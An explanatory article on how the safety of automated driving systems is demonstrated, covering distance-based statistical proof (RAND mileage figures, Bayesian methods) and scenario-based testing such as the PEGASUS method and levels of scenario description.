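# Scenario-based and distance-based safety testing of automated vehicles

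## What must be shown before a driverless car is released

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for all or part of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged, with no human supervising. Such vehicles already carry paying passengers. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, launched its first commercial service in December 2018 (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*).

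Before a company releases an automated driving system (ADS) onto public roads, it has to show that the system is safe enough, and two testing methods supply much of the evidence. Distance-based testing (also called mile-based testing) measures how often the vehicle fails over the distance it drives in ordinary traffic. Scenario-based testing measures how well it handles chosen traffic situations in simulation, on a track or on the road. Researchers still disagree about how much either method proves.

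### What changes when nobody supervises

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, counts as driving not only steering and braking but also watching the surroundings, recognising objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination.

Many ordinary cars already automate some of the driving. SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car can hold its lane and its distance from the car ahead at the same time, but the driver must keep watching. At Level 3, the automated driving system drives by itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over. A driverless taxi that operates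 only in a local area is Level 4 and may have no steering wheel. A Level 5 car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. The dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that "you are driving" when driver support is switched on and "you are not driving" when automated driving is switched on, even if you are in the driver's seat.

Crossing that line changes what the manufacturer has to prove. Suppose a car's camera misses a lorry standing in the lane. At Level 2 the driver should be watching and brake, so the manufacturer can argue that an attentive person will catch the mistake, although people may not stay attentive. At Level 4 nobody is watching, and the same miss may end in a crash. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) accordingly treats crash avoidance at Levels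 3 to 5 as part of the ADS's own job. The manufacturer also has to show that a vehicle with no driver aboard can perform what the European Commission calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop when it cannot properly continue.

Whether a driverless car is safe enough is judged by comparison with human driving, but the rules differ on the comparison. EU law treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 use a competent human driver as the standard, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Treaty parties have until the end of January 2027 to block the binding version (United Nations, 2026). The two standards differ because manually driven vehicles include those with drunk, tired and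 distracted drivers, and a competent driver is presumably none of these. Under either standard, the safety claim covers years of driving that the vehicle has not yet done.

### The terms of a safety claim

An ADS below Level 5 drives only within its **operational design domain** (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and traffic, in which its makers designed it to work. One example is a system that parks a car in a garage after the owner has got out. Its manufacturer does not need to show that it can join a motorway. For this use, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to set its own limit to suit the car park, taking account of how narrow it is.

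A narrow ODD therefore reduces what a manufacturer must prove. However, *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* points out that the manufacturer must also ensure that the ADS does not leave its ODD. For example, if a taxi's ODD excludes fog, the company has to show that the taxi will notice fog that forms during a trip and deal with it, which may be harder than showing that it drives well on a clear day.

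**Verification** means checking whether the system meets its specification, and **validation** means checking whether it is safe in real traffic. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast in referring to a system's "specified and intended purpose". Suppose a specification requires the car to stop for pedestrians at marked crossings. Engineers test the car at a hundred crossings, it stops at every one, and verification is complete. Once in service, the car meets a man stepping out between two parked vans, forty metres from the nearest crossing. It may do everything in its specification and still hit him. The fault is in the specification, and checking the car against it could not have revealed that. Neurohr and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of writing safety requirements,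 since a requirement may be clear and consistent with the others but still not useful.

Engineers and statisticians use the word **failure** differently. The European Commission defines it as a component or system ceasing to behave as intended because of a hardware or software fault. Zhao and colleagues use it for whatever event the assessor has decided to count, such as a crash, a death, a near-miss, or a human test driver taking over. Measuring how often a vehicle fails in traffic requires this wider sense, and the assessor must choose the event beforehand. A taxi that clips a parked car's mirror has failed if the assessor counts every contact but not if the assessor counts only injuries, so two companies can publish very different failure rates for identical driving.

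The ODD defines which situations a vehicle may meet, and the **operational profile** is the probability distribution of the situations it meets in service. Two taxis of the same model, approved for the same city, have the same ODD but different operational profiles if one does airport runs before dawn and the other works the streets around primary schools in mid-afternoon. If the software has a weakness with small children, it will show up far sooner in the school taxi, and the people in and around that taxi will bear more of the risk. A failure rate measured under one profile therefore may not hold under the other.

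All of this must come together in a **safety case**, a document that others can examine. It sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim might be that a car will stop in time for a child who runs out from behind a parked van in a residential street. Test runs with a child-sized dummy are evidence. The argument connects the two by showing that the dummy is a good enough substitute for a child, that the speeds and distances match those of real streets, and that the number of runs is sufficient.

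The argument is the part most easily neglected. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, requires a structured explanation of why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claims. Test reports alone do not meet this requirement, however many there are. The firm also proposes that the manufacturer report on the system and the operator report separately on its deployment. This is sensible because a vehicle that is acceptable on one route may not be acceptable on another.

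### Broken parts, and systems that work but are not good enough

An ADS can be dangerous because something in it has broken, for example if a steering motor seizes or a computer crashes. Protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems is called functional safety. Its main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization.

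An ADS can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera, and the software then misclassifies a white trailer as sky. Neither the camera nor the software has malfunctioned, but the system is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call protection against this danger the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and it is the subject of ISO 21448. The European Commission calls it operational safety and attributes the danger to missed or false detections, to fog, rain and shadows, and to foreseeable mistakes by passengers and other road users.

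Under ISO 21448, engineers may drop a hazardous behaviour from further analysis if the people involved can generally control its consequences or if those consequences are harmless. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through one of the standard's own examples, in which an automatic emergency braking system brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the car behind runs into the back. Such collisions are neither generally controllable nor harmless, so unintended braking must still be analysed. Removing the driver makes the exemption harder to claim, because the driver is the person best placed to control the consequences of a mistake.

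From there, Betschinske and colleagues describe an iterative process. Engineers set a limit on the acceptable residual risk, the risk that remains in service after testing and repair. They search the design for insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Where they find too much danger, they improve the system or restrict its use, and begin again. Once the design looks acceptable, they test it in known hazardous scenarios. They must then also show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough, for which the standard recommends exploration in real traffic and long-term fleet tests. Monitoring continues after release, partly to check the estimate of residual risk.

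Safety engineers addressed this second problem later than broken parts. MISRA, which publishes guidance on vehicle software and safety, issued guidelines for automotive safety arguments in 2019 that covered only ISO 26262, and added a separate argument for SOTIF in 2020, according to its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). Deliberate attack is a third danger, and BSI's British specification *PAS 1881:2020* (2020) treats cybersecurity, like functional safety and SOTIF, as a component of system safety. The frequency of ordinary traffic situations is a poor guide to what attackers will do, because they choose when to attack.

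The dispute over testing is mostly about SOTIF. Broken parts matter too, since a driverless car needs some way to stop safely after its steering has failed, but a vehicle has a finite list of parts, and engineers can study how each one breaks and add a backup where it matters. There is no finite list of traffic situations. Neurohr and colleagues describe traffic as an "open context" that keeps changing: new kinds of vehicle appear, legislators change the rules, and human drivers may start to behave differently in response to automated vehicles. A list of situations that was complete during development may be incomplete by the day of release.

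Machine learning makes safety harder to demonstrate. Much of the software that recognises objects learned to do so from examples, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that a minor change in its input can lead to a wrong classification. If a car stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat, that is some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that it will stop for one in a patterned coat. This kind of insufficiency appears only when its triggering condition occurs. Testers can wait for the condition to arise in traffic, or try to anticipate it and create it themselves.

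### Two kinds of evidence

In distance-based testing, which car makers have long relied on for driver assistance, vehicles drive within their operational design domain (ODD) while testers record failures and infer a failure rate. The testers don't select the situations, which arise in traffic roughly in the proportions of the operational profile, provided that the test routes and hours resemble those of the later service. The method therefore includes situations nobody thought of, which is a great strength. But it is slow, since serious crashes are so rare that a demonstration may take millions or even billions of miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, and it exposes the public to a system whose safety is still in question. Developers also update the software during testing, and it is not obvious how far miles driven by an old version count in favour of a new one.

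Scenario-based testing starts from a list of situation types, such as a car cutting in ahead on a motorway. Testers set the details of each (the speeds, the gap, the state of the road), decide what counts as a pass, and run it. Neurohr and colleagues describe the aim as deriving test cases from a "manageable set of scenario classes". In a simulator, a child can step out from behind a van thousands of times, at slightly different moments, without danger to anyone, whereas a test fleet might wait years for one such encounter. However, people choose what to test, and experts cannot guarantee that their list is complete. Recorded traffic can help only with situations that appear in the recordings. Simulator results also depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road.

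Neither method is an obvious replacement for the other. Neurohr and colleagues regard distance-based testing as infeasible from Level 3 upwards because of the distances involved. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it. These positions are compatible, so the evidence from road testing may be both indispensable and impossible to obtain before release.

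Betschinske and colleagues also distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system imposes on society, for example its rate of fatal accidents. A scenario test measures microscopic risk, but a decision to release thousands of vehicles depends heavily on macroscopic risk. Estimating macroscopic risk from scenario tests requires knowing how often each situation occurs and what happens in situations that nobody tested. Zhao and colleagues stress that even a company that has covered every item on its list does not know its residual risk from that alone. Test miles provide direct evidence about the average risk, but only for the traffic and software that produced them, and they may include too few failures to support a conclusion. So what can a company justifiably claim about future driving from a clean record over many miles, or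 from a pass in every scenario of its catalogue?

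## How many miles a statistical proof takes

If a test fleet has driven a long way without a death, the vehicle may be safe or the result may be luck. To see how much luck would be needed, a statistician calculates how often a vehicle that is only just unacceptable would drive the same distance without a death.

Let r be the death rate per mile at the limit of what the assessor will accept. A vehicle with exactly that rate completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − r, and n miles with probability (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost equal to e^(−rn), which shrinks as the miles add up. An assessor who wants confidence C, say 95%, keeps the fleet driving until the probability is down to 1 − C, here 5%. Solving for the distance gives

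n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, used the death rate for human drivers in the United States as its benchmark, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That is about three times the average distance between deaths at the human rate, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the fleet would need 64 million miles, and at 99% it would need 422 million.

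The 95% means that a vehicle as dangerous as a human driver would fail the test 19 times out of 20. It does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than a human. The test is so strict that even a vehicle four times as safe as a human driver will fail slightly more often than it passes.

ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as designed but are not good enough, uses the same formula to decide when test driving can stop, but counts hazardous behaviour instead of deaths. Betschinske and colleagues point out that if the hazardous behaviour occurs before the distance is complete, the testers cannot simply extend the test, because a second chance would raise the odds of passing an unsafe system above the agreed 5%. If the behaviour is serious enough, they must modify the system and start a new test.

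### Three questions and a table of miles

A death-free test gives only a lower bound, since a real fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate precisely, and how far to show that the rate is lower than the human rate. They answered all three questions for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The years in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year in total.

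| What is counted (human rate) | Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures (95% confidence) | Measure the rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | Show a rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
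| Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating a fatality rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, that many deaths occur in about 8.8 billion miles.

Some writers say that proving an automated car safer than human drivers takes 5 billion miles, and others say 11 billion. Both figures come from Kalra and Paddock's report, and both assume a true improvement of 20% and 95% confidence. They differ in statistical power, the chance that the test will detect a real improvement. With 5 billion miles the power is only 50%, so a company with a better car would fail to prove it half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance the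 better car would be involved in about 99 deaths, against about 124 for human drivers, and the proof depends on distinguishing those two totals. If the car is only 5% better, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the normal distribution in their calculations, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young finds that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles, while a fleet in Sweden needs 1.9 billion because Swedish roads are so safe. The objection is correct for small numbers of crashes, but Kalra and Paddock derived their figure of 275 million miles without the normal distribution, and the approximation is reasonable at 99 deaths. The estimates differ mostly because Young asks only whether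 the fatal crash rate is below the human one. A vehicle can show this fairly soon if it has hardly any fatal crashes, but not if it is only slightly better than a human.

Another common complaint is that the 400-year figure assumes only 100 cars. In a mailing-list debate in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure silly. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. An aviation regulator can see afterwards that most large airliner types have had few accidents. But at certification, it needs to know whether a new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many people before engineers find the defect.

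I think Strigini is right about this. Large fleets now cover such distances. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but it was already carrying members of the public while it accumulated those miles.

### The German motorway target

German engineers reached a similar distance from a different starting point. In the PEGASUS research project, Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and others worked out how to test cars that drive themselves on motorways. Steininger (2019) presented the project's reasoning in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* on behalf of the testing company TÜV SÜD. Human drivers on German motorways cover an average of 614 million km between fatal crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car has half their risk would take 6.14 billion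 km of testing, or about 3.8 billion miles.

The failure-free formula requires only three times the average distance between human drivers' fatal crashes, or three intervals of 614 million km. A car with half the human risk would probably fail that test, because it would have 1.5 fatal crashes on average and only a 22% chance of having none. A longer test can allow a few crashes. Over ten intervals, human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average, and the chance of their having four or fewer is about 3%. The safer car would have five on average, and would have four or fewer a little under half the time. Ten intervals is therefore roughly the distance at which a car with half the human risk has an even chance of proving that it is safer than a human driver.

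Passing shows, with 95% confidence, only that a car's risk is below the human level. Showing that its risk is half the human level would take considerably more driving.

The same rule gives 6.62 billion km when applied to an older figure of 662 million km between fatal motorway crashes. For German roads as a whole it gives only 2.1 billion km, because in 2012 there was a fatal crash about every 210 million km. Motorways are an attractive place for engineers to begin because they have no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, but human drivers have so few fatal crashes there that an automated vehicle must drive about three times as far as on German roads overall to show it is safer. Steininger concluded that valid statistical proof is impossible before a car goes on sale, and that its safety must continue to be demonstrated in service.

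### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures rest on the assumption that each mile carries the same small chance of a death and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept this as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases but warn that it may not always hold.

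The crash rate is not constant, since a car is more likely to crash on ice than on a dry road. An average rate is still adequate if the test has the same operational profile as the later service, including the same share of driving on ice.

The human death rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock put it at 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, when a death-free test would have taken about 173 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator, gives 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as known exactly, although crashes and injuries often go unreported. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate increases the required distances further.

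A fleet has less evidence than its mileage suggests because its miles are not independent. A faulty map that sends one car the wrong way down a street may send fifty others the same way that afternoon. And a thousand trips past the same quiet junction provide much less evidence than trips past a thousand different junctions.

Deaths also come in clusters, because one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future, a website critical of the RAND calculation, therefore counts fatal crashes instead of deaths. The human rate for 2015 is then 1.03 per 100 million miles, and the failure-free distance is 291 million miles. The correction is sound, but it makes the test longer.

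The choice of roads matters more. Driverless Future notes that interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal crashes, so other roads had more than twice as many fatal crashes per mile. Interstates are also the quickest place to collect miles. If a company tested there and compared its fatal crash rate with the average for all roads, its car would look about twice as safe as it is. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) lists this among the ways in which companies have an incentive to cherry-pick a baseline. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require testers to argue that their routes cover the relevant hazards, including unknown ones, though testers cannot deliberately design a route to include those.

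### Every update threatens to restart the count

The assumption that most weakens a statistical proof is that the vehicle stays the same. Koopman thinks every software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate the experience gathered before it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the fleet drove them on the same version of the software.

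Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars drive about 420,000 miles in a week. If the software changes weekly and the count restarts each time, no version completes more than about 0.15 per cent of the 275 million miles required. Finishing the test within a week would take about 65,000 cars.

Suppose a car has driven 100 million miles safely, and engineers then correct the way it recognises cyclists at dusk. Nearly everything else about the car is unchanged, and the correction was meant to make it safer, but in software that has learned from examples, a correction in one place can alter behaviour in another. The retrained system may now be better with cyclists and slightly worse with motorcyclists. The 100 million miles cannot reveal this, because the car drove them with the old software.

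Driverless Future takes a more hopeful view of the same facts. When one car fails, the developer can correct the fault in every car at once, so the failure rate tends to fall with each failure found. The operator can also ground the whole fleet immediately. By contrast, bicycles with a weak frame may keep breaking for years after the maker discovers the fault. These advantages are a good reason to expect improvement, but an assessor can't use them to determine how safe the current version is.

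In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's road tests to forecast disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues (2020) recommend such forecasts for planning but argue against basing safety decisions on them. A disengagement rate that has fallen for four years can still rise with the next release, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires some road testing of each version.

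A more promising argument for still counting miles driven with earlier software relies on a backup system. Many designs have a simple safety system that monitors the main software and can, for example, stop the car. If this backup catches most mistakes and never changes, the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant as the main software changes. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation, because a new version of the main software makes different mistakes, and a backup that caught 99% of the old mistakes may catch far fewer of the new ones.

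### Counting lesser crashes

If deaths are too rare to count, testers can count injuries and lesser crashes instead. Driverless Future calls the neglect of lesser crashes the largest flaw in the RAND argument. A car that is much better than a human at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, and the website describes a car with far fewer injuries but many more deaths as hard to imagine. According to Kalra and Paddock's own table, 100 cars could test the injury rate in two months and the crash rate in one month if they had no failures.

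Counting injuries instead of deaths reduces the miles needed for a statistical comparison, which is a strong enough reason to change practice. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that comparisons of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers began to give clear results for injuries at 7.1 million miles. At that distance, a test based on deaths would have had almost none to count.

Inferring the death rate from the rate of lesser crashes is less reliable. American drivers in 2013 had about 174 reported crashes for every death, but an ADS need not have the same ratio. It might never bump into anything while parking and drive very well in slow traffic, but occasionally fail to detect a stationary lorry at 65 miles per hour. If it had half as many crashes as a human driver, but each was twice as likely to kill, its death rate would equal the human rate, though it would look twice as safe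 judged by crashes alone.

Driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, so the human ratio of crashes to deaths is only a rough guide for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's greatest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with smaller reductions in other types. A low injury rate is good evidence that a car is not terrible, but weaker evidence about a death rate of one in 100 million miles, especially when the company moves the car to faster roads.

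### Adding miles to what is already known

The failure-free formula considers only a vehicle's mileage, so it gives the same answer for a vehicle that engineers have spent ten years verifying as for an unverified one. Strigini finds this unrealistic, because nobody would put a vehicle on the road without good grounds for believing it safe. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence one already had. Littlewood and Strigini reasoned in the same way about aircraft in 1993 and found that flying an airliner before certification added almost nothing to confidence in a claim of one accident in a billion hours.

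Bayesian inference is the standard method for combining earlier beliefs with new data. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as the miles accumulate. With few or no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate. An assessor who chooses a prior for convenience may make the result too optimistic without noticing.

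Zhao, Salako and colleagues use *conservative* Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that this car meets its design goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

Suppose a company designs a car to be 100 times safer than a human driver and wants to show that it is at least as safe as one. In the worst case, good designs exactly meet the goal and bad designs have a death rate just above the human rate, where they are hardest to detect. Suppose also that 1,000 designs have the same evidence behind them, and that 900 are good and 100 are bad. If each drives 69 million miles, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones will have no deaths. If all we know about a design is that it had no deaths, the chance that it is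 good is 893 out of 940, or 95%.

So the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million, a cut of three quarters. For Kalra and Paddock's fleet it means about three years instead of twelve and a half. But if the assessor was only 10% sure at the start, there are 900 bad designs to weed out, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. (The two kinds of 95% also differ. Here it really is a probability that the car is safe enough, given the prior.)

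The reduction in miles is smaller than it looks, because the prior already gave 90% confidence and the driving raised it only to 95%. The 69 million clean miles also do little to test the prior. A car only ten times safer than a human would have a clean record over that distance 93% of the time, compared with 99% for a car that met the design goal. This prior also can never support a claim that the car is better than its design goal, however far it drives.

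Once deaths have occurred, the method makes the company's claim harder to support. Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement correspond to about 43 deaths. With 43 deaths and the same 90% prior, Zhao and colleagues need 79 billion miles to support the claim. They argue that this strictness serves public safety, since less cautious priors contain optimistic assumptions that nobody has justified.

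The method also lets a company count some of its old miles after a software update. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and engineers replace it with version B. If they are certain that B is no worse, all the old miles count and B needs none of its own. If they are 99% sure, B needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed, because the assessor was 90% sure that A met its design goal but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. Even at 99%, the 100-car fleet would need over ten months of driving for a single update, so the method does little to help a company that changes its software weekly.

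Later work has not removed the limit. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that keeps the same software but moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, they are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 traffic situations handled without failure in winter replace only about 120 in summer. Beyond a certain point, further winter driving adds almost nothing because it cannot show whether the seasons are comparable. They leave software changes for future work.

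A cautious prior also does not protect against poor records, because a less detailed log can lead to a more optimistic conclusion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, a long enough run of successes will restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log also records which kind of failure it was, and the assessor believes that a good monitor might almost never fail in that way, then under the most cautious prior no number of later successes will restore that confidence.

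The reduction in miles therefore depends on how well the company can defend its prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, verification of the backup safety system, and the record of similar systems. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn against relying too readily on that record, since a new implementation by a different team is not safe merely because the function is familiar. So much of the support for the prior has to come from testing the car itself, before the long drive begins, in situations that the testers choose.

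## How traffic is divided into scenario types

Most test miles are uneventful. On a motorway, a test car may hold its lane and its distance from the car ahead for hours, and after many such hours, another adds little. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) therefore propose varying the situations on purpose instead of waiting for different ones to occur in traffic.

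Scenario-based testing reduces the amount of testing by leaving some situations out. According to Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich, in *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS-Methode*, testers can drop situations in which nothing significant happens, near-duplicates, and situations that have no bearing on safety, such as a faster car cutting in ahead. The automated car need not react if the faster car pulls away, but it may have to brake hard if the faster car then brakes for a queue. Testers therefore need an exact description of each situation they drop, or they will drop dangerous cases along with the harmless ones.

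### The PEGASUS method

The PEGASUS project, which produced the German motorway target of 6.14 billion km, turned this idea into a procedure. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with 17 partners from industry and science. BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, puts its budget at 34.5 million euros, of which the economics ministry paid 16.3 million. The partners tested the procedure on a "motorway chauffeur", a Level 3 system that, according to Steininger, drives at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams, changes lanes and brakes in emergencies.

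The full procedure has 20 steps. In condensed form, the engineers:

1. collect knowledge from laws, standards and guidelines, and data from crashes, test drives, driving simulators and everyday traffic;
2. identify scenarios from both;
3. work out separately what the system must achieve, with human performance as the yardstick;
4. convert the recordings to one format and sort them into scenario types, each with a list of parameters and their ranges;
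5. attach pass criteria to each type;
6. choose parameter values and run the resulting tests, first in simulation and then on a track, and also drive on public roads;
7. evaluate the results and assess the risk;
8. build a safety argument from the results.

Testers do most of their testing in simulation, because it can cover every scenario type. According to Göhner and colleagues, they then take the cases that the system failed or barely passed to a test track, since simulators may not reproduce how violent manoeuvres affect the sensors. In one of the project's track tests, a soft dummy car moved into the test car's lane from the right, with two more vehicles as surrounding traffic. Road driving has a smaller role because it is too unpredictable for testing a particular scenario, but it can reveal situations that nobody has listed, which engineers add to the database.

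The method treats the system as a black box, so testers judge only how the car behaves. They focus on the limits of what the car can handle, which they first locate in simulation. Random road driving can easily miss those limits. However, searching in simulation finds only the limits that the simulator reproduces.

The safety argument has five layers. The lowest covers what makes the public accept automated driving, and the next sets overall goals, which the project took from the reports of a German ethics commission. The upper three layers contain specific safety goals, the methods for checking them, and the results. An assessor can trace any test result back to the goal it supports, which Göhner and colleagues regard as the method's distinctive strength. Tracing doesn't help with a scenario type that everyone overlooked, because that type has no test results.

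### One cut-in at four levels of detail

A **scene** is a snapshot of the road and everything on it, and a **scenario** is how scenes develop over a stretch of time. For example, a scene might show a car in the next lane with its indicator flashing, and the scenario might continue with that car moving over while the traffic behind it slows down. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) traces both definitions to a 2015 paper by Ulbrich and others. A scenario becomes a test case when testers add criteria for passing it.

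Menzel and colleagues defined three levels of description for scenarios, each suited to a different use. A functional scenario is described in words that safety experts can all understand when they discuss hazards. A logical scenario gives ranges of values, which engineers need for writing technical requirements. A concrete scenario gives a definite number for every parameter so that a simulator can run it. Other researchers later added an abstract level between the functional and the logical.

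A **functional scenario** is a description in words, such as "On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the automated car's lane, just ahead of it." The words have to come from an agreed vocabulary, which depends on the system. Menzel and colleagues point out that a motorway system needs terms for road layout and weather, whereas a system for parking garages needs terms for the building's layout and may not need terms for weather.

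An **abstract scenario** is a set of conditions that a computer can check. For the cut-in, the other car must start in the next lane and end in the automated car's lane. It must be ahead at both points and slower throughout. The conditions do not specify bends, rain or the number of lanes, so these can vary. Christian Neurohr and others defined this level in 2021, and OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry-standard language for describing scenarios, adopted their definition in 2022.

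Such a description leaves the computer to find movements that satisfy it. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) describe an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car must start 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, pass it on the left, and finish 5 to 10 metres ahead. Within minutes, their program works out a plan, turns it into realistic driving, and checks that the result meets the description.

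A **logical scenario** is a list of parameters with ranges. Four are enough for a simple version of the cut-in:

| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | Value (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 22–36 m/s (about 80–130 km/h) | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Speed of the other car | 15–35 m/s (about 55–125 km/h) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Gap when the other car reaches the lane marking | 5–100 m | 25 m |
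| Lateral speed of the other car | 0.5–2 m/s | 1 m/s |

These ranges are illustrative, although PEGASUS used the same 80–130 km/h for the automated car in an example where it approaches a traffic jam. A real project would take its ranges from recorded traffic where possible, and might add a probability distribution for each parameter. Neurohr and colleagues define a logical scenario in their 2025 paper as a function that assigns a concrete scenario to every point in a parameter space. Here the space is a four-dimensional box, and each point corresponds to one particular cut-in.

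Some combinations of parameter values don't belong to the scenario. If a program picks the two speeds evenly and independently from their ranges, the other car will be faster, and so pulling away, in about 30% of runs. Menzel and colleagues therefore allow conditions that link parameters, such as "the other car is slower". Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners have largely ignored such conditions, and that the common file format for logical scenarios has no standard way to write them.

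A **concrete scenario** has one value for each parameter, so that testers can run it. In the last column of the table, the automated car is closing the 25-metre gap at 10 m/s and will hit the other car after 2.5 seconds if neither changes speed. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars are 1.8 metres wide, an automated car in the middle of its lane has 0.85 metres free on each side. The other car, moving sideways at 1 m/s, enters its path after 0.85 seconds, when the gap is 16.5 metres. If the other car moved sideways at 0.3 m/s instead, the automated car would already be alongside when their paths overlapped, and the danger would be a side collision, which is a different scenario type.

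A concrete scenario fixes the starting positions and the other car's behaviour but not the response of the system under test, so the same specification can end in gentle braking or a crash. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish the specification written before a run from the complete record of movements during it, because the original definition of a concrete scenario did not make clear which one it meant.

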